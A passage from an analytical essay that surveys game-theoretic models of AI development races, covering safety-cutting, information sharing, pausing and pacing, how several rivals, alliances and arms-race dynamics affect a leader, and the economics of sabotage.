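If everybody knows the size of the lead, the leader sets its safety at the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9 and a lead of 0.45, the leader, A, chooses safety of 0.5, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Its rival, B, cuts safety to 0.05 and still loses. If A's lead were 0.9 or more, it could choose perfect safety. Armstrong and his co-authors found that learning one another's capabilities could make a race between bitter rivals more dangerous, because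 teams that discovered they were close would reduce safety.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object that a tiny advantage doesn't guarantee victory in a real race. They replace the certain win with a probability:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × advantage in performance))

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 5 and an 88% chance if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the 2016 model.

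In the paper's main simulation, knowing a rival's capability increases the chance of disaster only if m is above about 6. Below that, openness makes the race safer because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. Under secrecy, a weak team never finds out that it is effectively beaten and keeps taking risks. The race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability, which is hardly realistic for AI companies.

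A leader that wanted followers to give up would therefore have reason to show a large lead and hide a small one. If A keeps its best models private, B might continue partly because it doesn't know how far behind it is. But secrecy could also make B overestimate A's lead and give up too soon.

### When the leader shares its discoveries

A could instead pay B to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) argue in *The IAEA Solution* that this wouldn't work. If A paid in advance, B could take the money and resume racing. If A paid in instalments, it would stop paying once B was too far behind to be a threat, and B would foresee this and refuse.

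Sharing technology can solve the problem. Each time A makes a discovery, it gives B an older one, and in return B does no research on the dangerous technology. The gap stays the same, so B could still resume the race if A stopped sharing. B gets useful technology without paying for the research, A no longer has to fear being overtaken, and both avoid the accidents that B's research might have caused.

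Whether both would accept depends on the gap. In one numerical example, being first to a transformative AI has a payoff of 1 in every later period and being second has a payoff of −4.

| B's lag | Does A accept? | Does B accept? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Yes | No, it has too good a chance of overtaking |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more discoveries | No, B is too small a threat | Yes |

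Stafford and Trager's "Goldilocks effect" arises when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that a follower would keep doing research even with almost no hope of finishing first. If those advances are worth less, a distant follower will give up without any deal. Higher stakes can make a deal easier, because the leader is willing to share with a follower that is further behind.

They compare the arrangement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that agree not to build the bomb. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and nine have, though the protection of nuclear-armed allies also helps explain why the others haven't. But the treaty left several nuclear powers to balance one another, whereas in the AI version A is certain to reach transformative AI first and doesn't share the last discovery. The bargain would neutralise A's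 lead only if a gap of two discoveries were too small for A to dominate B afterwards.

### Who slows down first

Fear of a disaster could also make A slow down without any payment to B. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Their results depend on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the AI and how uncertain the technology is. They distinguish four outcomes:

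- Both race. This is most likely when the two are nearly level.
- Both pause, because each fears losing control too much to race.
- Either both race or both pause, depending on whether they trust each other.
- The leader pauses and the follower races, which they call Subversion.

A simplified version of the model, with invented win probabilities, shows how Subversion can arise. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −C. Pausing makes a state's AI safe, while a victory by a state that raced has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe, as in the original model. A wins 90% of the time if both states pause or both race, but 70% of the time if A pauses and B races.

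If B races, A gets 0.765 − 0.15C by racing and 0.7 − 0.045C by pausing, so A pauses if C is above about 0.6. If A pauses, B gets 0.255 − 0.045C by racing and 0.1 by pausing, so B races if C is below about 3.4. When C is between about 0.6 and 3.4, A therefore pauses and B races. A gives up some of its chance of winning because it has so much to lose from a catastrophe, and B uses the pause to catch up.

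Each state in this model chooses only once, so A can't resume when it sees B approaching. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and AI can advance faster. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Development costs nothing, so the company that is behind never saves money by quitting.

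If the risk is low, both companies race. At intermediate risk, there are two equilibria. In one, both race. In the other, called pacing, the follower goes at full speed while the leader eventually slows or pauses to let it catch up, and then both advance no faster than safety research. If the risk is high enough, racing throughout is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. Even under pacing, a leader that is already far ahead of safety research may prefer to continue, because waiting would take too long.

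This is the most favourable result for followers in any of these models, because the leader voluntarily gives up its lead. But profits in the model change smoothly with each company's capability, and neither company can gain a decisive strategic advantage. A government that expected permanent dominance would have much more to lose by waiting.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose companies see each other's models only six months after completion, and keeping pace with safety research means developing AI at half the maximum speed. A company that secretly stopped pacing could gain the equivalent of three months' full-speed work before its rival noticed. When the risk is high, companies can keep pacing however long the delay, but at intermediate risk they do so only if it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.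 METR's work inside Anthropic was a step in that direction, but rivals would need to see the results without redactions.

If stopping were permanent, each company might wait for the other to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), both companies stop at a limited level of technology if each can immediately see the other stop and knows that the other is rational. If news of a stop arrives slowly, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium. If each company also thinks the other is fairly likely to be a type that never stops, disaster is certain in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, slightly faster news can do harm, because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop.

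Some people argue that B should pause first. If B has no chance of winning, racing only pushes A to hurry, so B should stop and let A spend more time on safety. Suppose B values its own victory at 0, A's victory at −60 and a takeover by uncontrolled AI at −100. The chance of a takeover is 20% if B races, and 10% if B stops and A slows down. Stopping is then worth −64 to B, and racing with no chance of winning is worth −68. But under these assumptions, B should race if its chance of winning is more than about 7%.

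The argument also fails if B thinks A's victory would be as bad as a takeover, or if a second-best AI would help B protect itself. It also requires that A can see that B has stopped, and that A then uses the time for safety instead of extending its lead. With several followers, A might slow down only if they all stopped. Even a successful pause would leave A in front, so B would be accepting A's dominance in return for a smaller chance of disaster, unless A also agreed to limits on how it used its AI.

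Pacing requires the leader to wait, because the follower can catch up and adds no danger until it passes the leader. This argument instead requires the follower to stop, because it can't win and makes the leader less careful. A follower that misjudges which situation it is in could make a serious mistake.

### What the loser keeps

Much of the disagreement comes from what the models assume about losing. In the step-by-step race, the loser gets nothing, and B can save its money by quitting. Suppose instead that B loses 5 if it is defeated, whether it quits or comes second. Winning is now 14 better than losing, so it is worth spending the 10 needed to overtake A. A follower that fears domination may therefore keep racing when a company in the same position would give up.

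Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, separate the prize for coming first from the prize for coming second. Two identical states choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate, and acceleration by either imposes a shared cost on both. If one accelerates and the other doesn't, the slower state has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than one half. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if

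(½ − x) × (first prize − second prize) > shared cost

Suppose x is 0.3, the first prize is 100 and the shared cost is 10. If the second prize is 20, the left-hand side is 16, and each state accelerates whatever the other does. If the second prize is 60, the left-hand side falls to 8, and mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. Letting the loser keep 0.3 of the value of a safe victory has a similar effect in the simplified version of the model by Roussel and colleagues. B then stops racing against a paused leader once C exceeds about 2.1, instead of 3.4.

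The states in the RAND model are identical, with no leader or follower, so the model is more useful for explaining why both race than why one might quit. Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which states earn something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given period, and states earn more in the meantime from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration, the threat of future racing can sustain restraint. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Root (2026) models the United States and China in a series of games. In the first, the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes shared risks that accumulate over time.

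B has less reason to race if A would share the benefits of winning, but more reason if B's own research pays off even without a win. If each step earned B at least the 2 it cost, B would have no reason to quit even if it were certain to finish second. This is why Stafford and Trager find that a follower with no chance of winning may keep racing when ordinary advances are valuable enough.

AI in 2026 looks more like a race in which intermediate steps are useful than like a patent race. A company whose model is three months behind the best can still sell it or use it to improve other products. Moonshot, Amazon and Google have all kept releasing models while behind, which suggests that ordinary advances are worth pursuing or that the companies still hope to overtake the leader. But none of them has yet faced a leader that was plainly about to become dominant.

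Companies and states that fall behind might behave differently from each other. Investors can abandon a company that has no prospect of earning back its costs. A state can close its AI programme too, but this wouldn't protect it from domination, so it might put the money into a preventive attack or a coalition instead.

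## Do several rivals' own efforts add up against a leader?

Suppose B, C and D all stay in the race and build up their own AI. In the basic contest model, their combined threat to A's lead is much less than three times the threat from a single rival, because each of them is also competing with the other two.

### One strong player and several weak ones

The contest in the first section gave every player the same costs. Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants*, solved it for players who differ. Let the prize be worth 1, let a unit of effort cost player i an amount cᵢ, and let X be everyone's total effort. As before, player i wins with probability xᵢ/X, where xᵢ is its own effort, and it stops where one more unit would add only as much as it costs:

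(X − xᵢ) / X² = cᵢ

Multiplying both sides by X gives 1 − xᵢ/X = cᵢX. The left-hand side is the player's chance of losing. If N players take part, their chances of winning add up to 1, so their chances of losing add up to N − 1. Therefore

total effort = (N − 1) / (sum of the players' unit costs)

player i's chance of winning = 1 − cᵢ × total effort

Suppose a unit of effort costs 1 for A and 2 for each rival, perhaps because A's AI does work for which the rivals still need engineers. Against one rival, total effort is 1/3 and A wins 67% of the time. Against two, total effort is 2/5 and A wins 60% of the time, and against three it is 3/7 and A wins 57% of the time. A's chance never falls below 50%, however many rivals join. More generally, if each rival's cost is k times A's, A's chance never falls below 1 − 1/k.

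| Rivals' costs, compared with A's | A's chance against 1 rival | 2 rivals | 3 rivals | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 33% | 25% | 0% |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 50% | 45% | 33% |
| 2 times | 67% | 60% | 57% | 50% |
| 10 times | 90.9% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 90% |

Extra rivals therefore make a big difference only if they are nearly as efficient as A. A hundred rivals, each with twice A's costs, would reduce A's chances slightly less than a single rival with the same costs as A.

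In the terms used earlier, these efforts offset. A single rival with costs of 2 would take 33 points off A's chance of winning, but three such rivals together take off only 43. This is partly because the rivals divide the chance of winning among themselves, and partly because each puts in less effort when others join. If the prize is worth 100, a single rival puts in 11 units of effort, two put in 8 each, and three put in 6 each, while A's effort rises only from 22 units to about 24. If the three rivals had each kept putting in 11 units and A had stayed at 22, A's chance would have fallen to 40% rather than 57%.

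The weakest rivals may not take part at all. Suppose A's unit cost is 1, B's 2, C's 2.5 and D's 3. If only the first three take part, total effort is 2/5.5, or about 0.36. D would have a positive chance of winning only if its unit cost were below the inverse of that total, 2.75, so it stays out and A wins 64% of the time. *Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2009) gives a general rule for who takes part. When players are ranked from lowest unit cost to highest, player m takes part if (m − 1) times its unit cost is less than the sum of the unit costs of players 1 to m.

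A player's effort depends on its cost relative to the value it puts on winning. D would join in if it valued winning 10% more than the others did, as a state that feared domination might well do. But its effort would mostly replace effort by B and C.

A stronger B could also drive C out. If B cut its unit cost from 2 to 1, C would quit, but A's chance of winning would still fall from 64% to 50%. But several weaker rivals can sometimes do better as a group than one that matches A. Three rivals with 1.5 times A's costs would hold A's chance to 45%.

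Rivals could also lower one another's costs by sharing discoveries. If three rivals cut their unit costs from 2 to 1.5 this way, A's chance of winning would fall from 57% to 45%, so sharing can make their efforts compound. This works only if A benefits less than they do. If B published its model's weights and everyone's costs fell by a quarter, including A's, nobody's chances would change.

The model has one prize and one winner, so the 43% chance that A loses is the chance that somebody else wins. If the prize were world domination, D might gain little if B won it instead of A. The model fits better if the prize is less final, such as leadership in the next generation of AI.

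### When joining forces helps

Two rivals with unit costs of 2 have a combined 40% chance of beating A. If they merge and their unit cost stays at 2, their chance falls to 33%, because they no longer have to outspend each other. A merged rival with unit cost c wins with probability 1/(1 + c), which exceeds 40% only if c is below 1.5, so the merger would have to cut unit cost by more than a quarter to make A less likely to win.

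Much weaker rivals have less to lose by merging, because they spend so little that the competition between them hardly matters. If two rivals each have ten times A's costs, one or the other wins 9.5% of the time when they compete separately, compared with 9.1% after a merger. Cutting their costs by just over 5% would make up the difference.

A merger can be profitable for the rivals even when it helps the leader. With a prize of 100, two rivals with costs of 2 each expect a net gain of 4 apiece if they stay separate, or 8 in total. If they merge, they win less often but spend much less, so their expected net gain rises to 11. *Merger in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2000) finds that whether a merger is profitable depends on the number of contestants and on how decisive effort is. Two companies might therefore merge for the money and leave A safer. Two governments that mainly wanted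 to stop A would do better to stay separate, unless merging cut their costs a lot.

Rivals could make some large savings by pooling their AI development. Two programmes that each train a frontier model duplicate much of the work, and a single training run on their combined chips could produce a better model than either could train alone. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that doubling the input more than doubles the effect.

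*On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* (Skaperdas, 1998) finds that when three players have fixed amounts of strength, two of them ally against the third only if the contest has increasing returns, and that the weaker players tend to be the ones who ally. In the discussion of the balance of power, A, B and C had strengths of 45, 30 and 25. If chances are proportional to strength, A wins 45% of the time whether or not B and C unite. If returns are increasing, with chances proportional to the square of strength, A wins 57% of the time against B and C separately but only 40% against them together. Even if B and C then compete for the prize under the same rule whenever they beat A, allying raises B's overall chance from 25% to 35% and C's from 18% to 25%.

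The trading bloc in Davidson's growth formula also depends on increasing returns, since a larger economy grows faster. Rivals' military and industrial strength may not add up in the same way as their AI research, so a coalition could be worthwhile in one area but not in another.

Skaperdas's players cannot change how much strength they put in, but Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, let players choose their effort. Two of three players first fight the third together and then, if they win, fight each other. Effort reduces a player's utility in proportion to the square of that effort. In numerical tests across different distributions of strength, Esteban and Sákovics found no case in which both prospective partners wanted the alliance. The player left outside always gained from it.

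In their formulas, three equally strong players who all fight one another each have a 33% chance of winning, but if two of them ally, the outsider's chance rises to 54%. The allies try less hard because each leaves some of the effort to its partner, and because a joint victory only earns each of them a place in the next fight, which is worth 0.375 of the prize after subtracting the effort they expect to spend on it. Even if each partner would be fairly happy to see the other win, they still don't ally unless they agree completely on their goals.

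This result is a serious warning for B and C, but it assumes that they can't make a binding agreement. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch 2010), a survey, discusses several ways out of what economists call the paradox of alliance formation. One applies when the players have limited budgets and whoever spends most is certain to win. Two weak players can then gain by pooling their resources, provided that each has more than half of the strongest player's budget and the prize is large enough. Chips are scarce enough to make such budget limits realistic, but the United States has about seven times as much new computing power as China, so China has far less than half.

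People in laboratory contests also behave in ways that weaken alliances. *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (2015) reports that weakly motivated players have reason to join an alliance and let a strongly motivated partner do the work, so strong players prefer to stand alone. B, the most capable follower, might therefore be the least willing to join.

B and C could cooperate without merging their programmes. Huck and colleagues show in *Merger and collusion in contests* that whether cooperating firms should keep separate entries depends on how returns change with scale. It makes sense for B and C to keep both programmes if they follow different approaches and each faces diminishing returns, but to combine them if one big training run beats two small ones.

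Rivals could also keep separate programmes and divide any winnings in a way that encourages the weaker partner. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, work out the best way for a coordinator to do this without promising more in total than the prize is worth. Each partner's promised reward should be proportional to the square root of its unit cost, so the less efficient partner is promised more.

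If A's cost is 1, B's is 1.5 and C's is 3, C does not compete without help, and A wins 60% of the time. The coordinator should offer C a prize of 1.32 and B one of 0.93, which gets C to compete but lowers A's chance only to 59%. The method works much better for a stronger pair. In the paper's example, the opponent's cost is 9 and the partners' costs are 3 and 10. The partners were already the favourites, and their chance of beating the opponent rises from 82% to 91%.

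### When the race runs away

In a contest the players stop spending when it no longer pays, so their total costs can't exceed the value of the prize. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, who modelled arms races in the 1930s, left out the prize. In his equations each side arms in response to the other, and the burden of what it already has holds it back. For one leader with armament level x and n rivals with level y each, the equations are

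change in x = k × (sum of all rivals' levels) − a·x + g

change in each y = l·x − b·y + h

Here k is how strongly the leader reacts to its rivals, l is how strongly each rival reacts to the leader, and a and b measure how much cost restrains each side. g and h stand for ambitions or grievances that would lead each side to arm even if nobody threatened it. In an AI race, x and y could be spending on AI or the pace of development.

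Suppose the leader adds one unit. Each rival eventually adds l/b units in response, so n rivals add nl/b. The leader then adds k/a units for each of those, or nkl/(ab) in all. If this is less than 1, every round of reactions is smaller than the last and the race settles down. If it is more than 1, every round is larger. The race is therefore stable only while

ab > nkl

If a and b are both 1, and k and l are both 0.4, then kl is 0.16. The race is stable with six rivals, when nkl is 0.96, but a seventh raises nkl to 1.12 and the race escalates without limit. The next table gives the levels at which the race settles if g and h are both 1.

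| Rivals | Leader's level | Each rival's level | Total | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 50% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 12.3 | 34% |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 50 | 30% |
| 6 | 85 | 35 | 295 | 29% |
| 7 | No limit | No limit | No limit | – |

Each added rival improves the rivals' position relative to the leader, whose share of the total falls from 50% to 29%. But the sixth rival lowers that share by only about one percentage point, and by then the total is nearly six times as large. If the rivals spend on weapons, or on AI that nobody has had time to make safe, they could all be in more danger even though the leader is less dominant.

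These rivals respond only to the leader. If they also reacted to one another with the same strength of 0.4, the race would become unstable once there were three rivals, as in a race between A, B, C and D. If instead the leader responds only to its strongest rival and the rivals respond only to the leader, the race stays stable however many rivals there are. Whether A responds to its rivals' combined efforts probably depends on how they behave. A would have more reason to do so if B, C and D had formed an alliance.

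The states in Richardson's model don't look ahead and have unlimited budgets. Real governments run short of money or chips, and can negotiate when they see the race accelerating. The model is most useful as a warning that an extra rival can have a small effect at first and a very large one near the stability limit. Nobody knows the values of k and l for AI, so we can't use it to work out how many rivals would be too many.

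### More teams and the risk of disaster

A similar trade-off appears in the model from the previous section in which teams gain speed by cutting safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used that model to study the effect of the number of teams. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The next table sets μ to 2, so the greatest possible capability is worth twice the speed a team loses by being perfectly safe. It also sets enmity to 1, so each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

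| Teams | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is again its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. That lead averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

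Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability affects who wins much more than cutting safety does. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. This happens because only weak teams cut safety much, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one.

These are averages over random capabilities. Once everyone knows who is ahead, only the gap between the first two teams matters. Suppose A's capability is 1.5, B's 0.9 and C's 0.7. The gap between A and B is 0.6, so with an enmity of 1 the risk of disaster is 40%. Adding any number of teams weaker than B would not change that risk or make A less likely to win.

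Armstrong and his co-authors recommend encouraging teams to merge, because fewer teams usually means less risk. But a merger could create a stronger second team. If B and C merged and reached a capability of 1.3, A's lead would shrink to 0.2 and the risk would rise to 80%, but A would still win. In a less predictable race, the merger would also give the combined team a better chance of winning.

Making defeat less harmful to the losers can lower the risk without removing any team. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every developer to give away much of any enormous profit. If the winner gave 80% to causes that each team valued half as much as its own victory, the effective enmity would fall from 1 to a third. The risk after B and C's merger would then be 40% instead of 80%. The proposal is weakest where domination is possible because,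 as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a winner might become powerful enough to ignore the courts and break its promise.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models how fast laboratories progress from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory.

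| Laboratories | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

More laboratories make each one race harder for two reasons. Each considers only its own share of the danger it causes, and that share shrinks as the number of laboratories grows. Each also has more rivals to take the prize from. With two laboratories, each would accept a month's delay only if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.05. The minimum reduction rises to 0.083 with three laboratories and 0.106 with four.

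Players in the basic contest do the opposite and cut back as more join. Each player there bears the full burden of its own effort, whereas in Gan's model the main drawback of speed is a danger that everyone shares. Real laboratories both pay for their chips and share the danger, so it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

Gan assumed the figure of 75% for three laboratories, taking it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the competition so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. The results for other numbers of laboratories follow from those choices, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Gan further assumes that, at any given pace, the total hazard is the same however many laboratories there are. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of hazard,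 the laboratories may slow down as their number rises above three, but the total risk still goes up in every case Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five.

A weak rival deciding whether to enter the race would have to weigh how much its entry lowers the leader's chance of winning against how much it raises the risk of catastrophe. In the contest with costs of 2, a third rival lowers the leader's chance by only 3 points, from 60% to 57%. In Gan's model, going from three laboratories to four raises the risk of catastrophe by 6 points. This is only a rough comparison, because the numbers come from different models and Gan's laboratories are all equally capable. But it suggests that entering might not be worthwhile for a state that can't get close to the leader, unless it thinks domination would be much worse than the alternatives or it expects other benefits from its own AI.

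One laboratory's restraint has only part of the effect of removing a competitor. If one of Gan's three laboratories almost stops capability research, the other two slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

Other simulations suggest that the number of competitors isn't all that matters. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played an AI race, choosing each round between slow, safe progress and faster, risky progress. Risky choices didn't rise or fall steadily as the number of players increased from three to five, and the pattern differed between models. The models could often recite the rules but were worse at keeping track of the game, so this is weak evidence about how governments or companies would behave.

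Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, varied which simulated developers competed with each other. Developers were much less likely to ignore safety when a few of them competed with many others and most competed with only a few. Arranging them in a regular grid, where each had the same number of competitors, made almost no difference.

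In Gan's model, laboratories would also slow to the pace of the common rule without having such a rule if they all published their findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. This would also remove the leader's advantage, but the leader would have to publish everything too, and one that hoped to dominate its rivals would have good reason to refuse. Gan adds that real releases are delayed, that laboratories keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

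## Will several rivals share the cost of hindering the leader?

Rivals that only build up their own AI compete with one another as well as with the leader, whereas sabotage can target the leader alone. But a rival that weakens the leader also helps every other rival, including those that took no part in the sabotage.

### Why the leader attracts most sabotage

Suppose the highest scorer wins a prize, and A is on course to score 10, B 8 and C 6. B can win only by bringing A's score below 8, and damaging C would not help. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics of sabotage, concludes that contestants usually target their most able rival. *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen, 2003) finds the same among employees competing for promotion.

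Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a laboratory contest in which three players competed over several rounds. Those who were ahead before the final round attracted the most sabotage, and players who expected this worked less hard in the early rounds. A leader in AI might instead keep working and hide its progress.

Sabotage may also fade when the leader is very far ahead. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that Spanish footballers were less likely to be sent off when one team led by several goals, and that jockeys interfered with one another less when their horses were unevenly matched. But a state that feared permanent domination might continue its sabotage because, unlike a losing football team, it could not try again later.

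The leader can use sabotage too. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) models a knockout contest in which the strongest player meets the third strongest in one semi-final, and the second strongest meets the weakest in the other. If the strongest is far enough ahead, there is an equilibrium in which only it interferes, by helping the weakest player, who then reaches the final more than half the time. Similarly, the leader in an AI race might give technology to its weakest rival to make trouble for its closest one.

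### Why sabotage weakens as rivals multiply

In the first section's contest, A put in 6 units of effort, B 2, and C and D 1 each, so A had a 60% chance of winning. If B halves the effect of A's effort, from 6 units to 3, A's chance falls by 17 percentage points, to 43%. B gains about 9 of those points, and C and D gain about 4 each without doing anything.

The more rivals share the benefit of sabotage, the less the saboteur gains. A single rival putting in all 4 units would gain 17 points. If two equal rivals put in 2 units each, the saboteur would gain 8.6 points, and with three equal rivals it would gain 5.7. With a prize worth 100, sabotage that cost 8 would be worthwhile for one of two rivals but not for one of three. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, the economist Kai Konrad first made this argument in 2000. A rival that increases its own effort avoids this drawback, because it improves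 its chances against everybody.

There is little evidence on whether larger contests have less sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite an experiment in which the number of contestants made no difference, but each act of sabotage in that experiment hurt all of the saboteur's opponents, so no other contestant benefited. In some real contests where participants rate one another, sabotage has been more common in the larger ones.

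Konrad's contestants want to win the prize. If B mainly wants to stop A from winning, it benefits just as much when D wins instead, so its benefit from hindering A doesn't shrink as the number of rivals grows. But B would still rather have someone else hinder A.

### Independent attempts and the volunteer's dilemma

Suppose each rival tries to disable A's programme and has a 30% chance of success, regardless of whether the others succeed. The chance that at least one succeeds is 30% with one rival, 51% with two and 66% with three. Each extra rival raises the chance, but the total for three is less than 90% because more than one attempt may succeed.

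Now suppose that one rival's effort is certain to stop A. Stopping A is worth 100 to each rival, and whoever acts gives up 25. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced this kind of game, in which one volunteer can provide a benefit for everyone.

A rival that acts gets 75. A rival that waits gets 100 if anybody else acts and nothing otherwise. In the equilibrium where all rivals behave alike, each acts with the same probability, and acting and waiting must be equally good. Waiting is worth 75 only if there is a 25% chance that all the others wait too. With two rivals, each therefore waits 25% of the time, and both wait about 6% of the time. With three, each waits half the time, and all three wait 12.5% of the time. For m rivals,

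chance that nobody acts = (cost / benefit)^(m/(m − 1))

| Rivals | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that independent 30% attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 49% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 34% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% | 3% |

More rivals therefore make A safer in the volunteer's dilemma and less safe when they make independent attempts. Waiting doesn't benefit the rivals, since each expects 75 on average, the same as it would get by always acting. They would do better if they agreed on a single volunteer, but each would want it to be another rival.

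According to *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, a volunteer is more likely to come forward when inaction would do more harm. If stopping A were worth 200 to each of three rivals instead of 100, the chance that nobody acted would fall from 12.5% to about 4%. If the benefit stayed at 100 but A's retaliation doubled the cost to 50, that chance would rise to 35%. Nobody would act if the cost exceeded the benefit.

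Experiments only partly support the model. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that people volunteer less often in larger groups, as the model predicts. But the model also predicts that larger groups will more often have no volunteer, and this has not generally happened. A few extra volunteers are enough to reverse the predicted pattern. If each of ten rivals acted 20% of the time instead of the predicted 14%, the chance that nobody acted would be 11%, which is lower than the model predicts for three rivals. *Let George Do It* also notes that many large groups overcome free riding in practice.

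### Which situations resemble which calculation

Covert operations come closest to being independent attempts. B might tamper with A's training data while C hacked A's power supply, and one could succeed even if the other failed. But if both relied on the same software flaw, A could defeat both by fixing it. If three attempts each had a 30% chance of success and always succeeded or failed together, the chance that any of them succeeded would still be only 30%.

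A missile strike on a crucial data centre, or an embargo by the only country that makes some essential machine, is more like the volunteer's dilemma, because one state can do the job while the others do nothing. An embargo that needs three suppliers fits neither calculation, because all three must hold firm. If each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all three would is only 51%.

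The 51% and 66% figures for independent attempts also assume that every rival tries. Suppose an attempt costs 25, has a 30% chance of success and would be worth 100 to each rival if it worked. If nobody else tries, B's expected gain is 30, which exceeds the cost, so B tries. C's attempt would matter only if B's failed, so it would raise the chance of success by 21 points. C's expected gain of 21 is less than the cost, so C does not try. Neither does D, and the chance of stopping A remains 30%.

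A second attempt would be worth 21 to each of the three rivals, or 63 in total, so all three would gain by splitting the cost. Without an agreement to split it, all three would try only if an attempt cost less than 14.7.

If rivals can choose how much to spend, the one with the most at stake may pay for everything. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik and Lee, 2025) models two groups competing for a prize that affects every member of the winning group. In one type of equilibrium, only the member of each group who values the prize most makes any effort. Suppose stopping A is worth 100 to B and 60 to C. B spends until one more unit of spending would bring it a benefit of 1. That unit would be worth only 0.6 to C, so C spends nothing, and the two together spend no more than B would have spent alone.

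Some members of Baik and Lee's groups would suffer if their own group won. In the other type of equilibrium, only the member of each group that would lose the most from its group's victory is active, and it works to make the group fail. A coalition member that earned a lot by selling to A might behave this way.

### What underdogs did in the laboratory

Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2004), in *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests*, gave 180 students in Bonn the chance to sabotage one another. The students played in fixed groups of three for 30 rounds, with ten groups in each of six versions of the game. In each round, players first decided whether to sabotage one or both of the others, which cost 5 points per target and made effort more expensive for that target. They then chose how much effort to make, and a wheel of fortune picked the winner, with each player's chance proportional to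 their effort. The winner got 1,500 points and the others 500 each.

In two versions, all three players had the same costs. The other four mixed favourites with underdogs, for whom effort cost 40% more. In half the versions, players learned who had sabotaged them. The next table shows how often players in the mixed groups sabotaged each kind of opponent.

| Group | Saboteur and target | Saboteurs anonymous | Saboteurs identified |
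|---|---|---|---|
| Two underdogs, one favourite | Underdog against favourite | 73.7% | 55.7% |
| | Underdog against underdog | 66.8% | 41.8% |
| | Favourite against underdog | 49.8% | 60.7% |
| One underdog, two favourites | Underdog against favourite | 49.5% | 43.2% |
| | Favourite against favourite | 61.2% | 41.8% |
| | Favourite against underdog | 54.5% | 36.3% |

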